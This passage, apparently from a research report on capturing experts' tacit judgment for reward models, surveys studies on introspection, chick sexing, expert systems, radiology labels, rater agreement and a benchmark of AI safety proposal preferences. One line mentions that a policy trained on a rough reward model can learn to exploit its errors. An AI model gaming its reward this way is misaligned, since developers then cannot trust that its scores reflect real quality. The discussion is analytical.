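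This experiment also met Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants were still more accurate than the outsiders, with average correlations higher by .17 for homes and .25 for films.

Morris and colleagues tested ordinary people's personal preferences, not expert assessments, and they supplied the list of attributes. Someone judging a research proposal has to work out which features matter before she can say how much they matter, and tacit knowledge makes that first step difficult. Participants' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-reflection did not predict it. A developer therefore cannot find the experts who understand their own criteria by asking them how self-aware they are.

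### How novices learned to sex chicks

Hatcheries need to separate male and female chicks within hours of hatching, and the differences are tiny. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts "claim that in many cases they have no idea how they make their decisions". Professional sexers nevertheless sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second.

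Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers were seeing. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of the anatomy in a set of photographs. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers compared the bumps and noticed that the males' were convex, while the females' were flat or concave. Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy". When the researchers showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was diagnostic.

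In a test of the rule, 36 students and faculty members with no experience sorted 18 photographs, half of males and half of females. Half the participants then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shapes to look for. Everyone sorted the photographs again in a different order.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the instructions | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
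| Novices without the instructions | 59.0% correct | 54.1% correct |
| Five professional sexers | 72% correct | (one attempt only) |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from .21 before the instructions to .82 afterwards. This is strong evidence that the rule captured much of what the professionals were using on these photographs, whereas a higher score alone could have come from a cue the professionals ignored. The two groups of novices were at different universities, so the comparison was not fully randomised, but both groups started at almost the same level.

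A minute's reading did not turn novices into professional sexers. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the novices had not learned to handle live birds, which professionals can press on the bump to make its shape clearer. Professionals also said they matched chicks to remembered "types". They estimated needing about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and several years to learn the rare types, for which the simple rule often fails.

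Part of the professionals' knowledge was easy to state, and the rest was a large store of unusual cases. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. In Collins's terms, the rule was relational tacit knowledge, which had gone unstated because nobody had asked the right question. An expert who says she cannot explain her verdicts may also just need to be asked better questions.

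Biederman and Shiffrar knew the sex of every chick in the photographs, so they could show that the instructions improved accuracy. The funder of a research proposal has no known correct answer to compare judgments against. With proposals, the same experiment could show that a written criterion makes novices agree with experts, but not that the experts are right.

### Interviews that draw out more

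Experts may struggle to describe their skill because practice has made it automatic. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that learners start with explicit instructions, gradually stop needing them, and eventually forget how to break the skill into steps. Larrick and Feiler add that experts' accounts of their general strategies are often incomplete or inaccurate, so researchers who model expert judgment have to combine several techniques.

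One such technique is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed. It avoids general questions such as "What makes a good proposal?" and concentrates on one difficult case that the expert remembers well. The interview goes over the same case several times:

1. The expert tells the whole story without interruption.
2. She and the interviewer put the events in order and mark the points at which she made a decision or saw the situation differently.
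3. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what else she considered doing.
4. The interviewer changes details of the case, asking whether she would still have made the same decision and what a beginner would have missed.

A reviewer, for example, might be asked about a proposal she almost accepted. Asking what would have changed her mind could reveal a criterion she would never have listed. Asking what she expected also matters, because experts may not think in terms of separate features. Larrick and Feiler report that experienced firefighters think about what caused a fire and what it will do next, whereas novices think more about its colour and heat.

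Another approach is to ask people to think aloud while they work. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot did this with chess masters, he found that they quickly thought of a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less direction. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* considers whether people miss some of their own mental processes simply because they aren't paying attention to them. If so, training their attention should bring the weights they report closer to the weights their choices imply.

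These methods can produce much more detailed accounts than a comment box does, but a detailed account can still be wrong about what caused the expert's verdict, so its criteria are best treated as hypotheses. A developer could test them by giving them to novices, as Biederman and Shiffrar did, and checking whether the novices' verdicts on individual proposals move closer to the expert's.

### When giving reasons changes the judgment

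Asking for reasons can also affect the judgment itself. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated at .55 with trained tasters' rankings, compared with .11 for those who had.

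Wilson and Schooler propose that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words and then base their judgment on it. For example, a student might find chunkiness easy to describe and so give it more weight than it had in her first reaction. This fits Polanyi's view that a clue works differently when a person attends to it directly.

In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, and so did another group who rated every course on every attribute. Rating the attributes seemed to make students' opinions more moderate, so they distinguished less between the courses. A reviewer who has to score ten criteria before giving an overall verdict might be affected the same way.

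The jam result is more famous than the evidence justifies. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, from the MIT Press Reader, points out that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused some of the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five students explained each jam immediately after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

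In a related effect called verbal overshadowing, describing a face from memory makes it harder to recognise. In the original 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who listed American states and capitals. Later studies suggested a much smaller effect, so 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance.

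Zwaan (2014), whose laboratory took part, explains in *Verbal overshadowing* that the first round mistakenly put the description and an unrelated filler task in the wrong order, so the laboratories ran a second round, which let them compare the effects of timing. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) found that people who described the robber immediately after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than people who gave no description. Those who described him 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing. It may matter little to a reviewer who can reread the proposal, and more to an examiner who describes an oral presentation from memory before grading it.

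Most of this evidence comes from people without special training. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) report that giving reasons changes people's attitudes most when they know little about the subject, so experts may be less vulnerable. Someone who has judged hundreds of proposals can draw on more relevant reasons than a student who has tasted five jams.

Some disruptions still affect experts, though. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Some first read an accurate list of all the signs visible in the photograph, only some of which were relevant to the diagnosis. The list made residents, who were still in training, more accurate, probably by drawing their attention to signs they would have overlooked. But it made experienced family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, and their usual way of examining a photograph seems to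 have led them to the relevant signs and past the others.

Written criteria can therefore help novices and hinder experts on the same task. However, the doctors received their list from someone else, so the experiment did not test whether writing their own reasons would have had the same effect. The jam and robbery experiments tested the effect of people's own words, but not on experts. Neither kind of study directly tests whether experienced reviewers give worse verdicts when they have to justify them, which is the question that matters most to a developer.

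### Collecting reasons with verdicts

A developer who wants both a verdict and a reason should normally record the verdict first and not let the expert change it while writing the reason. This prevents the writing from changing the verdict, but an expert who knows she will have to explain her choice may still pick whichever proposal is easier to defend. The developer can measure this effect by asking for reasons on a random half of the comparisons. If experts prefer the more conventional proposal 50% of the time when they give no reasons and 65% of the time when they do, the request is changing their verdicts. The developer would need outcome labels to tell which set of verdicts is better.

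Checking whether an expert's reason matches her verdict is a weak test of the reason. In the jam experiment, the students' reasons matched their own ratings very well, even as those ratings moved away from the experts'. A better test is to change the feature that the expert named. If she says she preferred a proposal for its control condition, the developer can remove it and show the edited version to comparable experts who have not seen the original. If their verdicts hardly change, the control condition was probably not the main cause. The developer can also ask an outsider to guess the expert's reasons, then see whether the outsider's account or the expert's own better predicts her next 50 verdicts.

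A reviewer's stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the verdict. If a reviewer writes that a study has too few participants to detect the expected effect, a statistician can check the claim without knowing whether it influenced the reviewer's verdict. Such comments can expose errors in the work and suggest items for a rubric.

However, reasons are a poor substitute for the verdicts. Spangher and colleagues found that preference models capture less of people's unstated preferences as developers emphasize stated criteria more, but the reverse does not happen. A developer who trains a reward model on the original verdicts and stores the reasons separately can later test whether the reasons explain the verdicts.

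## Field studies of systems built from experts' rules and labels

Laboratory experiments can isolate what influences a judgment, but nobody has to rely on the results. Field studies follow people building or buying a system that has to work. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI developers built programs from rules that specialists stated in interviews. Many later developers instead trained models on specialists' conclusions. Both methods failed to capture some of the specialists' expertise.

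### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge, often in the form of if-then rules, to a narrow problem. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. One of its rules covered patients with bacterial meningitis when the evidence of the cause was only circumstantial. If such a patient was taking corticosteroids, MYCIN counted this as evidence for three kinds of bacteria, with a strength of 0.4 for *E. coli* and less for the other two.

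Programmers called knowledge engineers obtained such rules by interviewing experts. In *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's developers describe how the expert proposed a rule, and the engineer coded it and reran old cases to check that it hadn't caused errors. The expert then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and they repeated the cycle. The developers considered the slowness of this cycle one of the key problems in building an expert system. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* called the difficulty a "well-known and crucial bottleneck", and researchers came to call it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

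The hardest part was helping the expert organise what she knew. The engineer knew little about the field, and the vocabulary that experts use with novices was probably too crude for solving difficult problems. Experts also struggled to put a number on the strength of a rule. Seeing similar rules helped some of them, because they could then place the new one above some and below others. Training reward models on choices between two answers, instead of absolute scores, avoids the same difficulty.

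Interviews could still bring out a good deal of unwritten knowledge. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) reports that no medical textbook contained the 55 rules in PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests. MYCIN also did well in several formal evaluations.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes how gaps in MYCIN's rules became obvious when researchers tried to use them to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. GUIDON could not tell a student why steroids pointed to certain bacteria, because the rule included the link but not the reason for it. It also could not explain MYCIN's strategy. Whoever wrote the meningitis rule had chosen to check for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, but the program stored only the order, not the reason for it. Sometimes the order was arbitrary,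 because MYCIN tried competing rules by number, and the numbering could determine whether it asked about alcoholism or steroids first.

Clancey points out that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because she can reason about why the rule holds. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reviewed several real projects and found that the encoded knowledge often did not include its own limits. Rubrics can have the same weakness. A rubric might require every research proposal to compare its method with a baseline, because a comparison shows whether an improvement is real. A grader given the requirement but not the reason may mark down a proposal to measure something for the first time, even though no baseline exists.

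The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Roy, summarises her criticisms. The engineers relied on interviews, which bring out only what experts are conscious of knowing, and did not watch the experts at work to see whether they did what they said. They usually interviewed one expert and treated that person's knowledge as the whole field's. They also assumed that all the useful knowledge was in the expert's head, when some of it belonged to the surrounding organisation and culture.

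Roy puts more of the blame on the rules, arguing that engineers who can store only formal rules will come to think of knowledge as formal rules. The two explanations are compatible. Watching the experts at work might have revealed more of what they knew, but the engineers would still have needed a system that could store it.

Others found the bottleneck less severe. D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, wrote from experience at an expert-systems company that obtaining expertise could be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the subject. Chan and Benbasat (1991), in *Case research on knowledge acquisition*, studied three projects, including one on the law of negligence. Conditions there were favourable because the expert had written a book on the subject, and the knowledge engineer had practised law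 for ten years and had already built a system with the same expert. In six sessions of about an hour and a half, they often finished each other's sentences, and the engineer suggested categories that the book had missed, such as damage from radioactivity. An interviewer with the same training as the expert knows what to ask, but may also share the expert's unexamined assumptions.

### Five AI tools in one hospital

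Machine learning seemed to avoid the bottleneck. Developers no longer needed an expert's rules, only a large set of examples with the right conclusion attached to each. Developers call these conclusions labels, and often the "ground truth". Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied a large American hospital that was deciding whether to adopt five tools built this way.

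The researchers spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a hospital they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, sat in on 31 meetings about diagnostic AI tools and conducted 22 interviews. They also read the tools' regulatory filings and more than 150 articles on diagnostic AI.

The managers began with the developers' published accuracy figures. Most were AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, but the labels determine which cases count as diseased.

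| Tool's task | Reported performance | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions (a measure similar to AUC) | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimate bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 for matching experts to within 12 months | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
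| Find cancer in mammograms | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
| Classify breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsy results, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist |
| Pick out urgent chest X-rays | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |

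All five tools did worse in the hospital's own trials than the managers had expected. Lebovitz and colleagues report the results in the managers' words, without figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. The brain tool's outlines included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The bone-age tool often disagreed with the hospital's radiologists. A manager who worked on the mammogram trial said the model was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others.

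### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues say the trials were disappointing because the labels contained experts' know-what but not their know-how, a distinction that goes back to Ryle and Polanyi. Know-what is the conclusion an expert reaches, such as "malignant". Know-how is how she reaches and checks that conclusion, which for a radiologist may include comparing earlier images, reading the patient's history, ordering another scan and asking a colleague.

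The ultrasound tool, for example, worked from two cropped images and did not use the patient's other clinical details. In the research on the mammogram tool, the researchers withheld patients' earlier images from the radiologists so that the humans and the tool would have the same information, but one manager called this arrangement "not even close to real practice". Lebovitz and colleagues describe these radiologists as labellers, but also report that the tool's labels came from biopsies. If the radiologists were the comparison group, the tool's lead of 0.11 was over people who lacked information they normally use.

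A model can learn an expert's tacit knowledge from her verdicts only to the extent that she had a chance to use that knowledge in reaching them. A reviewer of research proposals may normally look up the cited papers, try a rough calculation and return to the proposal the next day. If a labelling task gives her two abstracts and five minutes, a reward model trained on her answers will learn her first impressions, however skilled she is.

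Labels can also hide doubt. When the managers discussed one labelled case in detail, they decided that several diagnoses were equally likely and that recording any one as the truth would be unacceptable. A radiologist who is unsure about a patient can order more tests, but someone filling in a label usually has to pick one answer.

The evidence that the tools disappointed the managers is stronger than the evidence about why. The brain tool's developers had used clean research images, but the hospital's images were messier, so including half the scalp in an outline looks more like a failure on unfamiliar images than a lack of know-how. Radiologists also use different reference atlases to judge bone age, so the bone-age tool may have been correctly following a different standard.

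The two breast tools fit the explanation least well. Their developers relied wholly or partly on biopsies, which are better evidence of cancer than an opinion about an image. The hospital compared most of the tools' answers with one radiologist's judgment. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, the hospital usually could not tell which was right, so these tools may have been better than they looked.

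### What to ask about expert labels

At first, the managers judged labels by who had made them. One said she would trust the bone-age tool more if its labels came from children's radiologists who had read thousands of such X-rays rather than from newly trained college students. After the trials, the managers asked what information the labellers had used, and eventually whether anyone had checked the labels. One asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?"

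They found similar problems in the labels they had made themselves. When they put one of their own tumour outlines on a screen, they saw patchy areas in the centre and described very different ways they would have drawn it. One manager said the outline met their protocol, but the protocol might not be a good standard.

Unchecked labels make a tool's true accuracy hard to know. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that diagnostic errors affect 10% to 20% of cases. If 85% of the labels for a yes-or-no diagnosis are right and a tool matches 95% of all the labels, its true accuracy could range from 80%, if every mismatch falls on a right label, to 90%, if every mismatch falls on a wrong one.

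An overseer can ask similar questions about any set of expert verdicts:

- **Who gave the verdicts?** Experience should be in the particular kind of work, since a good chemist may be a poor judge of proposals in biology.
- **What could they see and do?** The overseer should compare the labelling task with how the same experts work when a real decision depends on them.
- **What happened to doubt and disagreement?** Two bone-age estimates of 8 and 12 years have the same average as two estimates of 10. Keeping the individual verdicts, and allowing "cannot tell" as an answer, preserves this information.
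- **What were the labels for?** Urbanside's managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients moved up the queue. In the same way, "good proposal" might mean original to one reviewer and likely to succeed to another.
- **Has anyone checked a sample against something other than opinion?** A biopsy can do this for a suspected cancer, and a later replication can do it for a research finding.
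- **Did the test labels come from the same source as the training labels?** If so, a high score shows that the model imitates its labellers well, including their shared mistakes.

How good the answers need to be depends on what the system will do. Urbanside's managers went ahead with further work on three of the tools despite their doubts. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement, and they hoped the bone-age tool would help them improve an uncertain method. They left the two breast tools undecided because they could not tell whether the benefits would justify the risks.

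A developer might similarly use a rough reward model to decide which proposals an expert should read first. Training a policy on the same model is riskier, because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Limits of the case studies

Lebovitz and colleagues studied one department in one hospital and had no versions of the tools trained on better labels for comparison. Their study shows that a tool with excellent published accuracy can disappoint the experts who try it, but not how often this happens or how much the labels contribute. The tools are also old, and each analysed only one to four images or scan sequences, whereas many current models can also read a patient's history. The history could supply some of the missing information, but it would not correct a wrong label.

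Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran spent four years at a large fashion company, where the same AI developers drew out employees' expertise for one project but failed to do so for another (*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, 2024). In the successful project, it was clear whose job the task was, the task was central to that job, and the people who did it worked in much the same way. Some expertise may therefore be hard to obtain because it is scattered among people who work differently, even if each of them could explain their own part. But the projects differed in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

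Researchers could test the explanation from the hospital more directly by randomly assigning comparable experts to judge the same cases either under typical labelling conditions or with the time, records and colleagues they normally have. If the second group's verdicts matched later outcomes much better, the labelling conditions would have caused the difference.

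## Studies in which several experts judge the same work

A developer who has no outcomes to compare experts' verdicts with can still test whether the verdicts are consistent. Studies do this either by having different experts judge the same work without seeing each other's verdicts, or by having one expert judge it twice, with enough time in between to forget her first answer.

If two reviewers give a proposal 8 and 5, the gap could be random error, but one of them may also be stricter, or they may want different things from a proposal. Having each reviewer score the same proposal twice helps to separate these explanations. If a reviewer gives it 8 in March and 5 in June, the gap is probably random error, since her standards are unlikely to have changed much. Any disagreement between reviewers beyond each reviewer's disagreement with herself must come from lasting differences between them.

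### Insurance quotes, biopsies and conference papers

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgment "noise", and a noise audit measures it by giving the same cases to many employees. getAbstract's *You’ve Got a “Noise” Problem and You Don’t Even Know It* describes an insurance company's audit in which staff independently judged the same five cases. Executives had expected the judgments to differ by about 10%, but they differed by 55%. For two premiums that average $10,000, a 55% difference means quotes of $7,250 and $12,750.

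The executives' guess was typical. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that 828 senior executives in various industries also gave a median answer of 10%. Companies can easily miss the disagreement because each customer normally gets only one quote. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. Disagreement is also hidden in a training set with only one verdict per item.

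Medical researchers have measured how often pathologists reading breast biopsies agree with other experts and with their own earlier diagnoses. Elmore and colleagues (2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. According to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread their own cases months later repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 53% of cases of atypia.

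So pathologists contradicted themselves on atypia almost as often as they contradicted the specialists. The two figures measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that most of the disagreement comes from borderline cases rather than from groups of pathologists applying different standards.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its own reviewing. For the 2014 conference, the organisers divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of these papers, and a larger experiment in 2021 gave a similar result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the 2021 figure falls to 16.0% if certain borderline decisions count as agreement.

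The committees agreed much less about which papers were outstanding. Of the duplicated papers at the 2021 conference, one committee chose 29 for talks and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Verdicts that separate excellent work from good work may therefore be much less reliable than verdicts that separate good from bad, which matters to a developer who wants a policy to produce excellent work.

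### Rating an expert without an answer key

A developer may also want to know which experts to hire. The simplest method would be to check each candidate's judgments against the right answers, but *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that right answers are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts.

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index that does without them. They argued that a good judge must have at least two properties: discrimination, which means responding differently to different items, and consistency, which means responding similarly to similar ones. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two in a ratio:

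CWS = variance of a judge's scores between different items / variance of her scores for the same item

The first name refers to the statistician William Cochran, who had independently proposed a similar ratio for comparing response scales (*Criteria for performance evaluation*, 2009).

Suppose two reviewers each score three proposals twice. Reviewer A gives the first proposal 9 and 8, the second 5 and 6, and the third 2 and 1. Reviewer B gives them 7 and 4, 5 and 6, and 3 and 5. The index is the variation between different proposals divided by the variation between repeat scores of the same proposal. With the usual statistical formula, it is 24.7/0.5, or about 49, for A and 1.5/2.33, or about 0.6, for B. B's scores for the same proposal vary more than her scores for different proposals, so they give almost no information about which proposal she prefers.

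Neither property is enough alone. A reviewer who gives every proposal a 5 is perfectly consistent, and one who scores at random gives different proposals different scores. But a reviewer who scores proposals by their length would do extremely well on both. The index can therefore identify people whose verdicts are too erratic to use, but not people whose verdicts are right. It also can fairly compare only experts who judged the same items, because a more varied set gives everyone a higher ratio.

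### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that most major papers on RLHF do not report how far their raters agreed. Their own study tested agreement on mental health advice, where mistakes can be fatal.

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models each answered every message, producing 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples.

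The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality they rated. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response set out the AI's limits, to 0.295 for active listening. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that agreement was worst on the most dangerous topics. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses about suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Responses about hallucinations had slightly more disagreement than those about suicide, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale, and disagreement was substantial on every topic.

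Much of the disagreement was systematic. Psychiatrist A scored responses higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. A always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold response might make them close the chat and not try again. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot see. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

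The researchers conclude that the disagreement came from coherent clinical philosophies and not from measurement error. The evidence is strongest on boundaries, because C's rule would explain the scores. If few responses included the reminder, nearly all would get the same low mark, and anyone with the data could check this by searching the responses for the reminder. The broader philosophies are harder to confirm, because the psychiatrists described them after scoring, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed how easily people give plausible explanations that are wrong. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

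The paper also describes its harm scales in two incompatible ways, with 5 first as the best score and later as the most harmful. C gave the highest scores on these scales, so it is unclear whether C found the responses unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

Even with a detailed form, the psychiatrists seem to have relied partly on an overall impression. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, although a response could easily carry a small risk of severe harm. A developer who collects eight scores per response may be getting far fewer than eight separate judgments.

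### Comparing one rater with a panel

Another study of medical advice seems to have found the opposite. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had 16 language models and 60 practising doctors write reports on 60 real outpatient cases. Five senior specialists scored the reports on nine aspects of diagnosis and treatment without knowing who had written them. The ICCs ranged from 0.748 to 0.940, and Xie and colleagues describe the ratings as highly reliable.

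These figures describe the average of five specialists' scores, whereas the range of 0.087 to 0.295 describes one psychiatrist's. Averages are steadier than individual scores, so the two are not comparable. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

and, going the other way,

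*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

For a panel of five with an ICC of 0.94, the ICC for one rater is 0.94 / (5 − 4 × 0.94), or about 0.76.

| Study and quality scored | Raters | ICC of their average | ICC of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: Western diagnosis | 5 | 0.940 | 0.758 |
| Xie and colleagues: prescription | 5 | 0.870 | 0.572 |
| Xie and colleagues: prescription, doctors' reports only | 5 | 0.668 | 0.287 |
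| Jafari and colleagues: active listening | 3 | 0.556 | 0.295 |
| Jafari and colleagues: all qualities together | 3 | 0.525 | 0.269 |
| Jafari and colleagues: boundaries | 3 | 0.223 | 0.087 |

The specialists still agreed more than the psychiatrists on most aspects, but the difference disappeared for prescriptions written by doctors. An ICC depends both on the raters and on how much the items vary. Some of the models in Xie and colleagues' study were very bad. One diagnosed the same lung condition in 42 of the 60 cases, and specialists can easily agree that such reports are worse than a competent doctor's. When the reports all came from practising doctors, the specialists had to make finer distinctions and agreed less.

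Agreement among experts can also fall during training. A developer might measure high agreement on a mixture of good and terrible answers. As the policy improves, it stops producing terrible answers, and the experts have to choose between answers of similar quality, on which they may agree much less.

A developer can also use the formula to estimate how many raters are needed. Raising a single-rater ICC of 0.269 to 0.8 takes 11 raters, and raising one of 0.087 takes 42. This assumes the new raters resemble the old ones. The formula cannot be used to detect errors that the raters share.

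Agreement can vary a good deal between tasks even within one field. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), reviewers judged 75 packages of instructions that help AI agents with medical research, and the single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.300. Reviewers disagreed about whether a package was ready for release for only 1 of the 15 study design packages, but for all 15 academic writing packages.

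### Ten researchers judging safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to raise agreement between experts on research proposals, where tacit judgment seems to matter most. Their benchmark, *TASTE*, tests whether a language model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged them.

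1. Four researchers read the three proposals for a question. Each one scored them alone, from 1 to 5, and rated her own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised her scores.

Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Those two had not taken part in her discussion, so a pair could not improve the result just by persuading each other.

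| Preferences included | Number | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, before discussion, any confidence | 370 | 53% |
| Same question, after discussion, any confidence | 353 | 49% |
| Same question, before discussion, strong confidence | 76 | 59% |
| Same question, after discussion, strong confidence | 65 | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 19 | 83% |
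| Final benchmark, including pairs from different questions | 92 | 77% |

Chance agreement is 50%, so the researchers' first preferences predicted each other's barely better than a coin toss would. Discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for strong-confidence preferences given after discussion. That figure has a margin of error of about 11 points because it comes from 65 comparisons, and it is the best of several combinations that Baig and colleagues tried, so the true improvement may be smaller. But agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave any strong-confidence preferences after discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores without a discussion gave only 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than average their views.

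The filtering discards most of the data. Requiring strong confidence keeps 65 of the 353 preferences on the same question, and also requiring a gap of at least two points leaves 19. To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues compared proposals written for different questions, which brought the total to 166. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

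The filters keep only the pairs on which one researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. They do not require anyone else to agree, so the 77% is not true by construction. But it describes the clearest choices, whereas a funder choosing between the two best applications usually faces a close one. Filtering therefore suits a benchmark, which needs labels that are likely to be right, better than a training set. A reward model trained only on the clear cases would have to extrapolate to the close ones.

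The filtering also excluded all the labels from four of the ten researchers, and two of the remaining six supplied 65 of the 92 final labels. A model could score badly on TASTE partly because its taste differs from theirs.

The human figure is an estimate. For many pairs, no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

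Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, choosing the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. All of these models came out by July 2026. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results show that the models trailed the researchers but don't establish which model had the best taste.

Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told judges not to do. The models did this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs from the same question, far below chance. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. More reasoning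 also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

### Four causes of disagreement

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. The percentages depend on how accurately the model classified the disagreements, but together with the other studies they suggest four kinds of disagreement that need different remedies.

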